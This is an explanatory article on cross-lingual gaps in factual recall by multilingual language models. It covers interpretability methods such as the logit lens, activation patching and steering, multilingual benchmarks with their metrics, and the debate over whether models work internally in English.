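# Why language models recall facts in English but not in other languages

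## What happens inside a model when it recalls a fact?

A multilingual language model learns to predict text in many languages from a very large collection of documents, much of it from the web. It picks up facts from these documents, but many of the facts appear in only one or a few languages. The model often answers a question correctly in one language and wrongly in another. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Kreeda Bharti, an Indian sports organisation whose Wikipedia article exists only in Hindi. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gives the correct founding year, 1992, when asked in Hindi, but often gives a wrong year when asked in Hebrew.

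In this example, Hindi is the source language, the one in which the model mainly learned the fact, and Hebrew is a target language. The cross-lingual gap is the drop in accuracy from source to target. In most of the research the source language is English, which dominates the training data of many models. English made up 89.7% of Llama 2's training data (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024, *Do Llamas Work in English?*), and many of these studies examine Llama 2 and its successors from Meta.

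### From a prompt to a prediction

Nearly all of these models are transformers, a type of neural network that works on tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still use because it is small and open, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The prompt "The main religion in Thailand is" is about six tokens long. Given this prompt, the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next.

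A lookup table first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 in that model. The vector for one token after one layer is an internal state. A layer does not replace the state it receives. It adds to it, in two parts:

new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes a weight for the current token and every token before it, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current state. Heads can't use later tokens, so information can move from "religion" to "Thailand" but not back. Only the state at the last token, "is", can draw on the whole prompt, and the model uses that state to predict the next token.

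The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block) works on one position at a time. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual analogy, a memory of keys and values. The first weight matrix holds many patterns, the keys, and each key activates a neuron when it matches the current state. The second matrix holds a vector, the value, for each neuron. The block adds up these values, each weighted by its neuron's activation. On this view, a fact could be a key that responds to "Thailand" and a value that pushes the state towards Buddhism. A real fact is unlikely to be a single key and value, and may involve many keys in many layers.

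After the last layer, the model multiplies the state at the last token by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities are positive and add up to 1.

Every internal state has the same length as the final one, so this last step can also be applied to a state from an earlier layer, such as layer 12 or 33. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist tried this in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, and named the method the logit lens. In one example, GPT-2 is given the abstract of the GPT-3 paper up to the words "We train GPT-3, an aut". The early guess is "oreceptor", which would make "autoreceptor", and later layers give the correct "oregressive". *Paths Not Taken*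 (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the method to a print statement, which a programmer adds to see a value while a program is running. The method gives a partial view, since a state may hold information that does not resemble any next word. This limit is important when the words it produces are in English.

### Three steps of recall in English

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and answer, such as (Thailand, main religion, Buddhism). The prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model must supply the answer. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) give the best-known account of this process in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They used about 1,200 English prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J, including only prompts that the model completes correctly. They found that recall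 happens in three steps.

Recall begins with the subject, and the subject's last token matters most. The name Pietro Mennea, for example, is split into four tokens (Piet, ro, Men, nea), and only the state at "nea" can draw on all of them. In the early layers, MLP blocks add a great deal of information about the subject to this state, whether or not the prompt requires it. When the logit lens is applied to GPT-2's state for "Iron Man" at layer 40, the top words include Marvel, Ultron, Avenger, armor and Stark. The associations can be loose. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the list includes Bangkok as well as Jakarta. Geva and colleagues took the top 50 words at each layer and counted how many occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose to nearly 50% in the higher layers. It fell by about 88% when they switched off ten consecutive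 early MLP blocks in GPT-2, and by less than 30% when they switched off attention instead.

The relation, meanwhile, has to get to the last token. Here the evidence comes from cutting connections. Geva and colleagues stopped the last token from reading chosen positions, over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and measured the probability of the right answer. Cutting off the non-subject tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%. Cutting off the subject tokens lowered it by up to 60%, and this damage peaked at higher layers. So the relation gets there first and the subject information follows, a pattern that also appeared when they varied the order of the two in the sentence. (A cut of this kind can miss information that has already leaked across in earlier layers, which is why they cut several layers at once.)

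In the last step, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to pull one attribute out of the enriched subject state. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention layer added to the last token a vector that the logit lens decodes as the final answer, compared with 31.3% for MLP blocks. This step involves real selection, because the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among all the words in the vocabulary in the subject's own state just before extraction. Some of the knowledge also seems to be stored in the heads themselves. In 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights already linked that subject to that answer.

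In the prompt "The main religion in Thailand is", the subject is probably one token, so enrichment happens at "Thailand". By the middle layers, the state there should hold information about Bangkok, the baht, the monarchy and Buddhism, among other things. The relation passes from "religion" to the state at "is". Attention heads in the upper layers then read from "Thailand", and because the state at "is" now encodes religion, they retrieve "Buddhism". A prompt about the currency could use the same enriched state to retrieve "baht".

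Lu and colleagues, who use the same example, looked for this sequence in Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. If the account is right, the logit lens at the last token should rank "religion" first in some layers and "Buddhism" first in later ones. At layer 16, a word for the relation ranked first in 43.3% of their English prompts. Correct answers appeared from layer 15 onwards and were most common at layer 21. Even in English, more than half of the prompts had no relation word in first place at layer 16, which may reflect the imprecision of the lens as much as how the model works.

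### Changing a state to see what it does

The logit lens can show that "Buddhism" can be read from the model's internal state at layer 20, but it cannot show that later layers use it. To test that, researchers intervene in the model, most often with activation patching, in which they copy an internal state from one run into another and see how this affects the output.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the technique with two landmarks. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal states, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with the state at one layer and position replaced by the saved one. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", that state carries information about which landmark is in the prompt. Repeating this for every layer and position gives a map of where the landmark matters. What the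 map shows depends on how the two prompts differ. If an Italian prompt about the Colosseum replaces the Louvre prompt, the fact stays the same and only the language changes. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, later used swaps between languages to study recall outside English.

The direction of copying also matters. Copying a state from a working run into a broken one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer. The reverse tests whether the state being replaced was necessary for the answer. The two tests can disagree, especially when two components do the same work, because the model can still produce the answer when only one of them is damaged.

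Patching experiments have also complicated the three-step account. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still calls a version of it the canonical picture, but the details vary more between models than early work on GPT suggested. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) added noise to the subject and then restored one component at a time. In GPT-2 and a small Llama model, restoring early MLP blocks did most to recover the answer, as expected. In a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring early attention did most. In one follow-up test, however, cutting those attention layers hardly reduced the effect, though a stricter version that zeroed their outputs pointed to attention again. The Qwen result is therefore only suggestive, and it comes from models with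 about 1.5 billion parameters.

A second complication is that recalling a fact usually takes several layers. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested which layers have to process a subject before the model can answer. For a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they sent the state for Merkel through a few selected layers and filled the layers in between with states from a run about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need Merkel's state in the layers in between. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, most facts needed more than one layer, often with gaps between them. Most facts could also be recalled through at least one other set of layers, usually deeper, that was enough by itself. A "stored copy" of a fact is therefore shorthand for something spread across layers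 and partly redundant.

The MLP blocks may not be where a model stores facts. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on random made-up facts. They found that the vectors of the subject tokens held the attributes, and the MLP selected the one that matched the relation. When they froze the MLP and gave it suitable new subject vectors, it handled an entirely new set of facts. This is a toy model, and Llama may not work the same way. But if large models work even partly like this, the spelling of a name would matter a lot, because "Thailand" and its Japanese equivalent "タイ" start out as different vectors.

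### Why the same question can fail in another language

All of the evidence from Geva and colleagues concerns English prompts that the model answers correctly. When the question about Thailand is in Japanese, the model starts from different tokens and has to produce a different one, "仏教" instead of "Buddhism", although the fact is the same. Models often go wrong somewhere between input and output. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) shows Llama 2 answering "Toronto" when asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, the sort of fact a model can get right in English. There are four candidate explanations for these errors.

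1. The model has no usable copy of the fact for that language. Whatever the English text left in the weights serves English questions only. Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, found that even a model that answers consistently in two languages need not rely on a shared representation, particularly when the scripts differ.

2. A copy exists, but the question does not reach it. Lu and colleagues argue that prompts in other languages often set off the recall steps too weakly, so that the right answer never forms in any language.

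3. The model finds the answer and loses it on the way out. In the Toronto case, Wang and colleagues could read "Ottawa" from the middle layers. The error came in afterwards, during the switch to Chinese.

4. The model holds the answer too weakly to give it reliably. Put the question many times and the answers scatter. Piratla and colleagues found that answers about Kreeda Bharti in other languages spread widely, but around the year that the model gives in Hindi.

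Wrong answers alone rarely show whether a model lacks a copy of the fact in the question's language or has a copy that the question fails to reach. *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) documents a "crosslingual knowledge barrier" in 15 models and 16 languages. The models struggle to use knowledge from one language when the question comes in another, but either explanation would produce that result.

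More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Lu and colleagues found errors of both the second and the third kind in one model. More than one problem may also affect a single fact, since a weakly held answer is presumably easier to lose in the last layers. Some failures, however, are not cross-lingual. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), which tests 23 models on regional knowledge, separates facts that the models answer only in English from facts on which they do no better than chance in English or the local language.

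The mix probably depends on the language as well. *NaijaFacts* (2026) put questions about Nigeria to eight models in four Nigerian languages and let them answer in English. If the models had found the answers but failed to express them in those languages, accuracy should have risen sharply. On average it rose by 1.9 points for Yorùbá and 0.5 for Nigerian Pidgin, and fell slightly for Hausa and Igbo. This is good evidence that failure to express the answer was not the main problem, at least in these languages. It does not establish the paper's broader conclusion that a model that fails in Yorùbá does not know the fact. The question was still in Yorùbá, and the results would have been the same if the model could recall the fact only when asked in English.

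## How large is the gap between languages, and how is it measured?

The first large tests date from 2020 and 2021 and used models that fill in a blank in a sentence instead of continuing a text. *X-FACTR* (Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) tested three multilingual models with prompts such as "Punta Cana is located in _" in 23 languages. Accuracy was below 15% even in English and Spanish, and below 5% in some languages with little training text, such as Marathi and Yoruba. One of the models, Google's multilingual BERT (mBERT), gave the right answer in only one language for half of the facts it recalled at all. English and Dutch, the most similar pair, had just 34% of their correct answers in common.

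Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021), in *Multilingual LAMA*, tested mBERT in 53 languages on an easier task, in which the model picks the most likely answer from a list of the right type, such as cities. Many facts had no translation in some of the languages, so they compared each language with English only on the facts available in both. In 32 languages, accuracy was less than 60% of English accuracy. But when they took the answer that the most languages agreed on, accuracy rose to 41.1%, compared with 35.0% for English prompts alone. mBERT could apparently produce some facts in other languages that it missed in English.

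### Consistency without accuracy

A model can be equally accurate in two languages and still be right about different facts. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, therefore proposed a measure called RankC, which ignores whether answers are correct. For each question, the model ranks a list of candidate answers from most to least likely, once in each language. RankC compares the two rankings. For one question with n candidates, the consistency is

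w₁ × P@1 + w₂ × P@2 + … + wₙ × P@n

where P@j is the share of the top j candidates in one language that are also among the top j in the other. The weights fall off quickly, so that agreement at the top counts most:

wⱼ = eⁿ⁻ʲ / (eⁿ⁻¹ + eⁿ⁻² + … + e⁰)

RankC is the average of this value over all questions. Qi and colleagues give an example in which a model ranks three candidates for the original language of *The Godfather*. When asked in English, the model ranks them Italian, English, Russian. When asked in Spanish, it ranks them Italian, Russian, English. The first choices match (P@1 = 1), the top two choices have one language in common (P@2 = 1/2), and the full lists contain the same languages (P@3 = 1). With weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the consistency is 0.88, although the model's first choice is wrong in both languages.

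Qi and colleagues used lists of about ten candidates, for which RankC gives first place 63% of the weight. They treat a score of around 63% or more as high. Two random rankings would score about 16%. Across 17 languages, the average was 25% for BLOOM-3b, a multilingual model with 3 billion parameters, and about 32% for two other models, so all three were closer to random than to highly consistent. Model size made little difference to consistency. From the smallest BLOOM model they compared to one five times larger, accuracy rose from 21% to 26%, but RankC rose by only 2 points.

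Researchers still use the measure, for instance in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026). One weakness is that a model can score high without knowing the facts, for example by always falling back on the same famous city in every language.

### One hundred facts in English and Swahili

Suppose a researcher asks a model about the same 100 facts in English and Swahili. The model gets 80 right in English and 50 right in Swahili, including 45 that it gets right in both languages.

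| | Right in Swahili | Wrong in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 45 | 35 |
| Wrong in English | 5 | 15 |

The raw gap is 80 − 50 = 30 points. This is the simplest measure, but it shows only the net difference between the 35 facts the model recalls only in English and the 5 it recalls only in Swahili. The gap would also be 30 points if the model recalled all 50 of its Swahili facts in English, or only 30 of them. In the second case, it would recall 20 facts only in Swahili, which would look much more like separate knowledge for each language.

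The overlap, which Jiang and colleagues used, is the number of facts right in both languages divided by the number right in at least one, which gives 45/85, or 53%. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) uses the same kind of ratio to compare other languages with English. The overlap would be the same if Swahili were the stronger language. It also depends on the model's accuracy in each language. With 80 facts right in one language and 50 in the other, it can't exceed 50/80, or 62.5%, however much the model shares between them.

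Transfer from English is 45/80, or 56%. This comes closest to measuring whether a fact known in English is also available in Swahili. But the model gets half of all the facts right in Swahili, so even if its answers in the two languages were unrelated, it would get about 40 of the 80 it gets right in English, only slightly fewer than the observed 45. The model may also have learned many of the 45 from Swahili text rather than transferring them from English. The measure also leaves out the 5 facts that are right only in Swahili, which could be local knowledge, lucky guesses or questions badly worded in English.

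### Questions from pages that exist in one language

Measuring transfer properly requires facts that the model could have learned in only one language. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) looked for such facts in Wikipedia to build the ECLeKTic benchmark, which covers 12 languages: English, French, German, Hebrew, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish. For each language, they sampled 100 articles that had at least 100 views in 2023 and no equivalent in the other 11 languages. One example is the German article on Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. The question about Kreeda Bharti also comes from this benchmark.

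Google's Gemini model wrote a question and answer from the first ten sentences of each article. Human annotators removed questions about general knowledge and added missing context, such as specifying that "Survivor" in a Hebrew question meant the Israeli version of the show. Machine translation then produced versions of each question in the other 11 languages, and a second group of annotators checked the results. This left 384 questions, or 4,608 counting all the language versions. A tested model has to answer them without web search.

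Goldman and colleagues report two scores. The overall score is the share of all items that the model answers correctly in both the source and the target language. The transfer score is the same count divided by the number of items that the model answers correctly in the source language, like 45/80 in the Swahili example. The overall score is therefore source accuracy multiplied by transfer. Gemini 2.0 Pro, the best model overall in early 2025, scored 41.6% overall and 65.0% on transfer, so it answered about 64% of the items correctly in their source language. In a series of Qwen 2.5 models, the overall score kept improving with size, but transfer largely levelled off at 14 billion parameters, and the larger models improved mostly by answering more items correctly in the source language.

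Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash that it could use knowledge from other languages raised its transfer score only slightly, from 62.3% to 64.4%. Naming the source language raised it to 70.0%, and adding the Wikipedia article's title in that language raised it to 75.8%. When the prompt included the article text in the source language, the score was 96.0%. The model could evidently understand the questions and write the answers in the target languages, so most of the difficulty lay in recalling the facts.

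All of this depends on Wikipedia being a good guide to the training data. A fact with no Hebrew article may still appear on a Hebrew news site. Goldman and colleagues repeated the test with more popular articles, each missing from at least one of the 12 Wikipedias, and found similar results. That makes it less likely that obscure topics explain the scores, but it doesn't show what was in the training data.

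### Scores from 2026

Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues published ECLeKTic results for 20 models in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (June 2026), including Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's open Gemma 4, both released that year. They asked every question ten times in each language and graded each answer by a vote among three of the 20 models. Goldman and colleagues used a different procedure for the 2025 scores, so small differences between the two sets of results mean little. The table gives selected results in percent, with source accuracy calculated as target accuracy plus the gap.

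| Model | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Gap (points) | Transfer score | HAT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.5 | 60.5 | 8.0 | 78.0 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.5 | 45.2 | 10.3 | 67.0 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.8 | 44.1 | 8.7 | 70.0 | 74.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 28.1 | 22.6 | 5.5 | 55.3 | 68.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 2.4 | 61.0 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.4 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 32.1 | 48.2 |

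Gemma 3 1B, the weakest model, has the smallest gap between languages, at less than one point, because it recalls almost no facts in any language. Gemini 3 Flash has a gap ten times as large but transfers facts between languages much better.

The transfer score also understates transfer when a model is unsure of its answers. Suppose a model is exactly as likely to answer each question correctly in the target language as in the source language, and this likelihood varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The model transfers perfectly, but on questions it answers correctly in the source language, it will be right in the target language only two thirds of the time. A more confident model will get a higher score even if it transfers facts no better.

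Bajpai and colleagues propose the HAT score (hardness-adjusted transfer) to correct for this. For each question, they plot how often the model is right in the target languages against how often it is right in the source language. The HAT score is the slope of a straight line fitted to these points through zero. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, the transfer score rose from 66.0% to 78.0%, but the HAT score rose only from 81.7 to 84.6. By this measure, most of the apparent progress came from higher accuracy in the source language. The HAT score ignores facts that a model never gets right in the source language, because they have no effect on the slope. It is also imprecise for weak models such as Gemma 3 1B, for which the 95% confidence interval runs from 35 to 61.

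Reasoning before answering more than halved Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap between languages, from 13.3 points to 6.4. About 96% of the reasoning text was in English even when the question was in another language, although Bajpai and colleagues did not see the model translate whole questions before answering. Scores for reasoning models therefore reflect more than the single pass from prompt to answer that most studies of internal states examine.

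Factual recall also seems harder to transfer than other skills. Bajpai and colleagues compared models whose training data ended before January 2025 with models whose data ended later. The median HAT score rose from 91 to 98 on school mathematics, from 73 to 88 on a broad academic test, and from 65 to 75 on ECLeKTic. They call progress on ECLeKTic stalled, which seems too strong for a ten-point rise, though a different grouping of the models showed almost no improvement.

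### When English is the weaker language

ECLeKTic covers 12 languages, all with a fair amount of text online. *INCLUDE-2.0* has more than 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages, 32 of them African, and a machine translation of each into English. It sorts the questions into four types:

- Region-agnostic questions have the same answer everywhere, as in mathematics or physics.
- Region-conditional questions have answers that vary by place, such as the speed limit.
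- Region-anchored questions concern a particular region but have well-documented answers, such as the date of a major historical event.
- Region-embedded questions concern things known mainly within one community, such as a traditional instrument or a local historical figure.

The four commercial models in the test scored an average of 14.5 points lower on region-embedded questions than on region-anchored ones. They also did better in the original language than in English. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 79.7% in the original languages and 71.2% in English, and GPT-5.5 77.5% and 71.3%. Most open models showed the more familiar pattern of doing better in English. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 34.7% in the original languages and 47.0% in English. Larger open models were more accurate on region-agnostic questions, but there was no reliable sign that the gap between English and the original language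 shrank with size.

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 11.9 points lower in English than in the original language on region-embedded questions, and 5.6 points lower on region-agnostic questions, where local knowledge should not matter. The advantage of the original language therefore comes partly from something other than local knowledge. Poor translation could explain this, since GPT-5.5 translated the questions and nobody checked all of them. The largest subject in the benchmark is language and linguistics, and a grammar question may make little sense in English. Models may also have seen some of the original exams in training. But the drop was roughly twice as large on region-embedded questions, so some of the advantage probably does reflect facts that are easier to recall in the local language.

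The opposite failure, where a model answers correctly in English but not in the original language, was only slightly more common for regional facts than for region-agnostic questions, by at most 5.8 points for any model. Much of this failure therefore seems to come from general difficulty with the language. The models appear to lack other facts altogether. As a group, they did no better than chance in either language on 13.6% of region-anchored and region-embedded questions. Among countries with many questions, the share of these failures was highest for Ghana and Nigeria.

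### What can distort the numbers

Translation errors are the most obvious worry, because a badly translated question tests something other than recall. Even a single French template can't be grammatical for Cyprus, Mexico and India, because "in" is "à" for the first, "au" for the second and "en" for the third. But the effect on the early benchmarks was small. When Kassner and colleagues had native speakers correct their machine-translated templates, accuracy rose from 18.1% to 19.4% in German, from 5.4% to 6.2% in Hindi, and not at all in Japanese. Errors of this size can't explain why a language scores less than 60% of the English figure. However, the model tested, mBERT, was weak, and bad questions might reduce a stronger model's accuracy more.

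Shared spelling is harder to rule out as an explanation. "Tobias Meister" is the same string in German, English and Indonesian, so a model that has linked the name to Brad Pitt in German text can reuse it. In Japanese it has to produce the name in another script. On ECLeKTic, Bajpai and colleagues found an average HAT score of 79.1 between languages with the same script and 61.7 between those with different scripts. The two other tests, which rely more on reasoning, showed almost no such difference. Goldman and colleagues found that Indonesian transferred about as well as the European languages in ECLeKTic, which share its script but are unrelated to it. This also suggests that the difference comes from script rather than language family.

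Some questions already contain the answer. Jiang and colleagues found that only 3% of the facts mBERT recalled were right in more than five languages, and in most of these the answer was part of the subject's name. This is also true of their best-known example of local knowledge. When asked who develops Tencent QQ, a messaging service, mBERT predicted "Tencent" in Chinese but "QQ" in English. They suggest this is because Chinese text mentions the company more often, which is plausible, but the model could also have copied the right word from the name in Chinese and the wrong one in English.

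Local knowledge can distort a comparison in either direction. A benchmark built from facts that are famous in English will favour English, and a set of Nigerian exam questions may favour Yoruba or Hausa. Lucky guesses can also look like local knowledge, because models have different default answers in different languages. When Kassner and colleagues asked mBERT where various things were created, its most common answer was Japan in English, Germany in German and Italy in Italian, although the facts were the same. A benchmark with many Italian products would make mBERT look knowledgeable in Italian. Models can also guess from names. *DLAMA* (2023) found that an English BERT model gave Madrid as the place of birth or death for more than half of the South Americans in its test, probably because their names look Spanish.

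Multiple-choice questions make guessing even easier, which can shrink the measured gap. If the 100 English and Swahili questions had four options each, a model could guess at random whenever it couldn't recall the answer. It would then need to recall only about 73 facts to get 80 right in English, and about 33 to get 50 right in Swahili. The real gap in recall would be 40 points instead of the measured 30.

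Scoring can also hide errors. Some researchers check only the first token of an answer, because this is quick and needs no judge. In Chinese, Antarctica is 南极洲 and South America is 南美洲, and both begin with the character for "south". If BLOOM's tokenizer treats that character as a separate token, a first-token test will count "South America" as right when the correct answer is "Antarctica". Wang and colleagues built their KLAR dataset partly because many older prompts put the answer in the middle of the sentence, which doesn't suit models that write from left to right.

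Checking the whole answer avoids false matches, but it can put languages with little training text at a disadvantage. Tokenizers tend to split words in these languages into more pieces, so the model has more chances to make a mistake. Jiang and colleagues allowed answers of up to five tokens in English, French, Dutch and Spanish, and up to ten in every other language. When they gave mBERT the number of tokens in the correct answer, its accuracy improved by 75% on average. A large part of what looked like missing knowledge was therefore trouble producing an answer of the right length.

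## Do the middle layers work in English?

A popular explanation for the gap is that multilingual models work in English internally. On this view, a model translates a Swahili question into English, recalls the fact and translates the answer back into Swahili. Each translation could introduce an error, and facts from English text would be the easiest to recall.

Wendler and colleagues tested this idea on Llama 2. Chinese made up only 0.13% of its training data, although with two trillion tokens in total this still came to 2.6 billion. They used three simple tasks:

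- Translation: the prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur" (flower), for the model to translate.
- Repetition: the model repeats a word in the same language.
- Cloze: the model supplies the word that fits a description, such as "ball" for something used in soccer and basketball. This task is the closest to a factual question.

"Do Llamas Work in English?" (Wendler et al., 2024) applied the logit lens to the last token at each layer of Llama 2 and compared the probability of the correct word with that of its English equivalent. It focused on 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary, because these can't be mistaken for English. It also tested German, French and Russian, leaving out words that begin with the same token as their English equivalent.

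For "fleur", the top word in the middle layers was "flower", and the Chinese word 花 replaced it only near the end. The averages for the translation and cloze tasks followed this pattern in all three sizes of Llama 2. Neither word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then fell, while the Chinese word's grew slowly and jumped in the last five layers. The English word also appeared in the middle layers, though less clearly, even when the model only had to repeat a German, French or Russian word. When it repeated a Chinese word, the probabilities of the Chinese and English versions rose together.

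Wendler and colleagues then took two further measurements on the largest model, which has 80 layers. Entropy shows how widely the lens spreads its probability over the vocabulary. At 15 bits, all of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would be about equally likely, and at 0 bits one token would be certain. Token energy shows how much of a state has any bearing on the next word:

E(h)² = average of cos²(h, u) ÷ average of cos²(u, u′)

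Here h is the state, u and u′ are token vectors from the unembedding matrix, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A state with low energy points mostly in directions that don't affect the lens's output.

| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Most likely language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to about 30% | Chinese |

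Wendler and colleagues suggest that layers 1 to 40 assemble tokens into words and larger units, layers 41 to 70 work on concepts, and layers 71 to 80 convert those concepts into words of the target language. Token energy stays low throughout the English phase, so most of the state is something other than the English word. Wendler and colleagues therefore propose that Llama 2 works in a concept space closer to English than to other languages, rather than concluding that it thinks in English.

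### What an English word in the middle layers could mean

The lens results fit at least three readings, which make different predictions about other experiments.

The middle layers could work in English, holding something specific to English that the last layers then translate. If so, activations inserted into the middle layers should work best when they come from English text, and a model trained on little English would have to work in some other way.

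Alternatively, the middle layers could form a shared concept space, in which "flower", "fleur" and 花 lead to nearly the same state. The lens would show the word nearest to this state, which happens to be English. If so, a concept's state taken from a German prompt, or averaged over several languages, should work just as well when inserted into a Chinese prompt. Other ways of reading the states might also show much less English.

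Or a model could have several pivot languages and use whichever is closest to the target. In that case, the language in the middle layers should depend on the training data, and it should change within one model when the target language changes.

### Why the logit lens can mislead

The logit lens can only decode a hidden state into tokens, so even a state that isn't specific to any language will appear as a word in some language.

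Suppose a middle-layer state represents the concept of a flower but contains no information about which language to use. The model learned the concept mainly from English text, so the lens gives "flower" a score of 9 and 花 a score of 6. After the softmax, the English word has a probability of 95% and the Chinese word 5%. If the last layers then add a component for Chinese that raises the score of 花 to 14 and leaves "flower" at 9, the probability of 花 rises to more than 99%. The lens would show a switch from English to Chinese, although the model never translated an English word.

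The vocabulary also favours English, whose words are more often single tokens. Among the words Wendler and colleagues tested, 55% of the French, 43% of the German and only 13% of the Russian were single tokens. The detour through English seemed weaker where a language had tokens for its own words, which suggests that some of the apparent use of English comes from the vocabulary.

The lens can also favour one word regardless of what the model is doing. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, used it on Llama 3 to test whether the model anticipates the role of the next name in a sentence, such as agent (the one who acts) or recipient. "Agent" almost always had the highest probability, whatever the correct role was. The correct role ranked first only after they subtracted each word's average probability.

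The lens is close to useless in early layers because training never requires their states to work with the unembedding matrix. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose a script, restricts its lens analysis to the last ten layers for this reason. The first half of Llama 2 may therefore still involve language, even though the lens shows no clear language there.

One possible remedy is the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer so that the layer's state better predicts the model's final output. But that output is in the target language, so the correction can remove the English that researchers are looking for. Wendler and colleagues decided against it for this reason.

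*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared both lenses with a method that doesn't use the vocabulary. For each layer, this method fits one cluster per language to states from texts in that language, then checks which cluster a new state resembles. The paper applied all three methods to the same states, from exam questions in ten languages other than English. In the later layers, the ordinary logit lens gave much more weight to English, while the tuned lens and the clusters favoured the language of the question.

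The clusters have their own bias: they are built from the model's states on texts in a known language, so they may mostly detect the language of the prompt. Bayazit and colleagues can show that the methods disagree, but they can't tell which one is right because there is no independent way to establish the "true" internal language.

However, their results do not show that the English phase is only an artefact of the lens. In translations between other languages, the same lens method showed English as a strong competitor in Llama 2, a weaker one in Aya-23, which Cohere trained on 23 languages, and weaker still in the more multilingual Apertus. So the lens probably exaggerates how English the states are, but it also detects real differences between models.

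### Moving a concept from one language to another

In *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), Dumas, Wendler and colleagues used activation patching to test whether Llama 2 7B represents concepts and languages separately. They ran the model on two prompts, one to translate the German word for "book" into Italian and the other to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. Then they copied the state at the last token from the book prompt into the lemon prompt, one layer at a time.

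Copying at layers 0 to 11 had little effect, and the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese. Copying at layers 12 to 16 changed only the language, and the model answered "limone", the Italian for lemon. From about layer 17, copying changed the concept too, and the model answered "libro", the Italian for book. The states at the end of the prompt therefore carried the target language before they carried the concept. Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order for factual questions. Copying the states at the word to be translated, instead of at the end of the prompt, changed only the concept, and the model answered "book" in Chinese.

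Given these results, the model could still have a separate version of each concept for every language and translate between them. To test this, Dumas and colleagues took states for the same concept from prompts whose input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and inserted their average into the model. The model became more likely to give the right Chinese word, whereas mixing separate versions should have made it less likely to. Averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages didn't help, so the improvement came from combining languages. Averaging across languages also helped in five other models, including Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and Aya-23 8B.

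This is good evidence against separate versions, at least for the simple nouns in the test, but weaker evidence against the idea that the model works in English. Averaging would work just as well if Llama 2 first turned the German "Buch" and the Dutch "boek" into the same English-based state.

Steering comes closer to separating these two readings. To steer a model towards a topic, researchers subtract the state for a contrasting text from the state for a text on the topic, and add the difference to the model's state as it writes:

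new state = old state + γ × (state for "love" − state for "hate")

The number γ sets the strength. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) made such vectors for 72 words from sentences in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. They tested the vectors on four large models: Aya-23 35B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Gemma 2 27B. They counted an attempt as successful if the output contained the chosen word and was coherent. Vectors from English generally worked better than the others, including vectors from the language the model was writing in.

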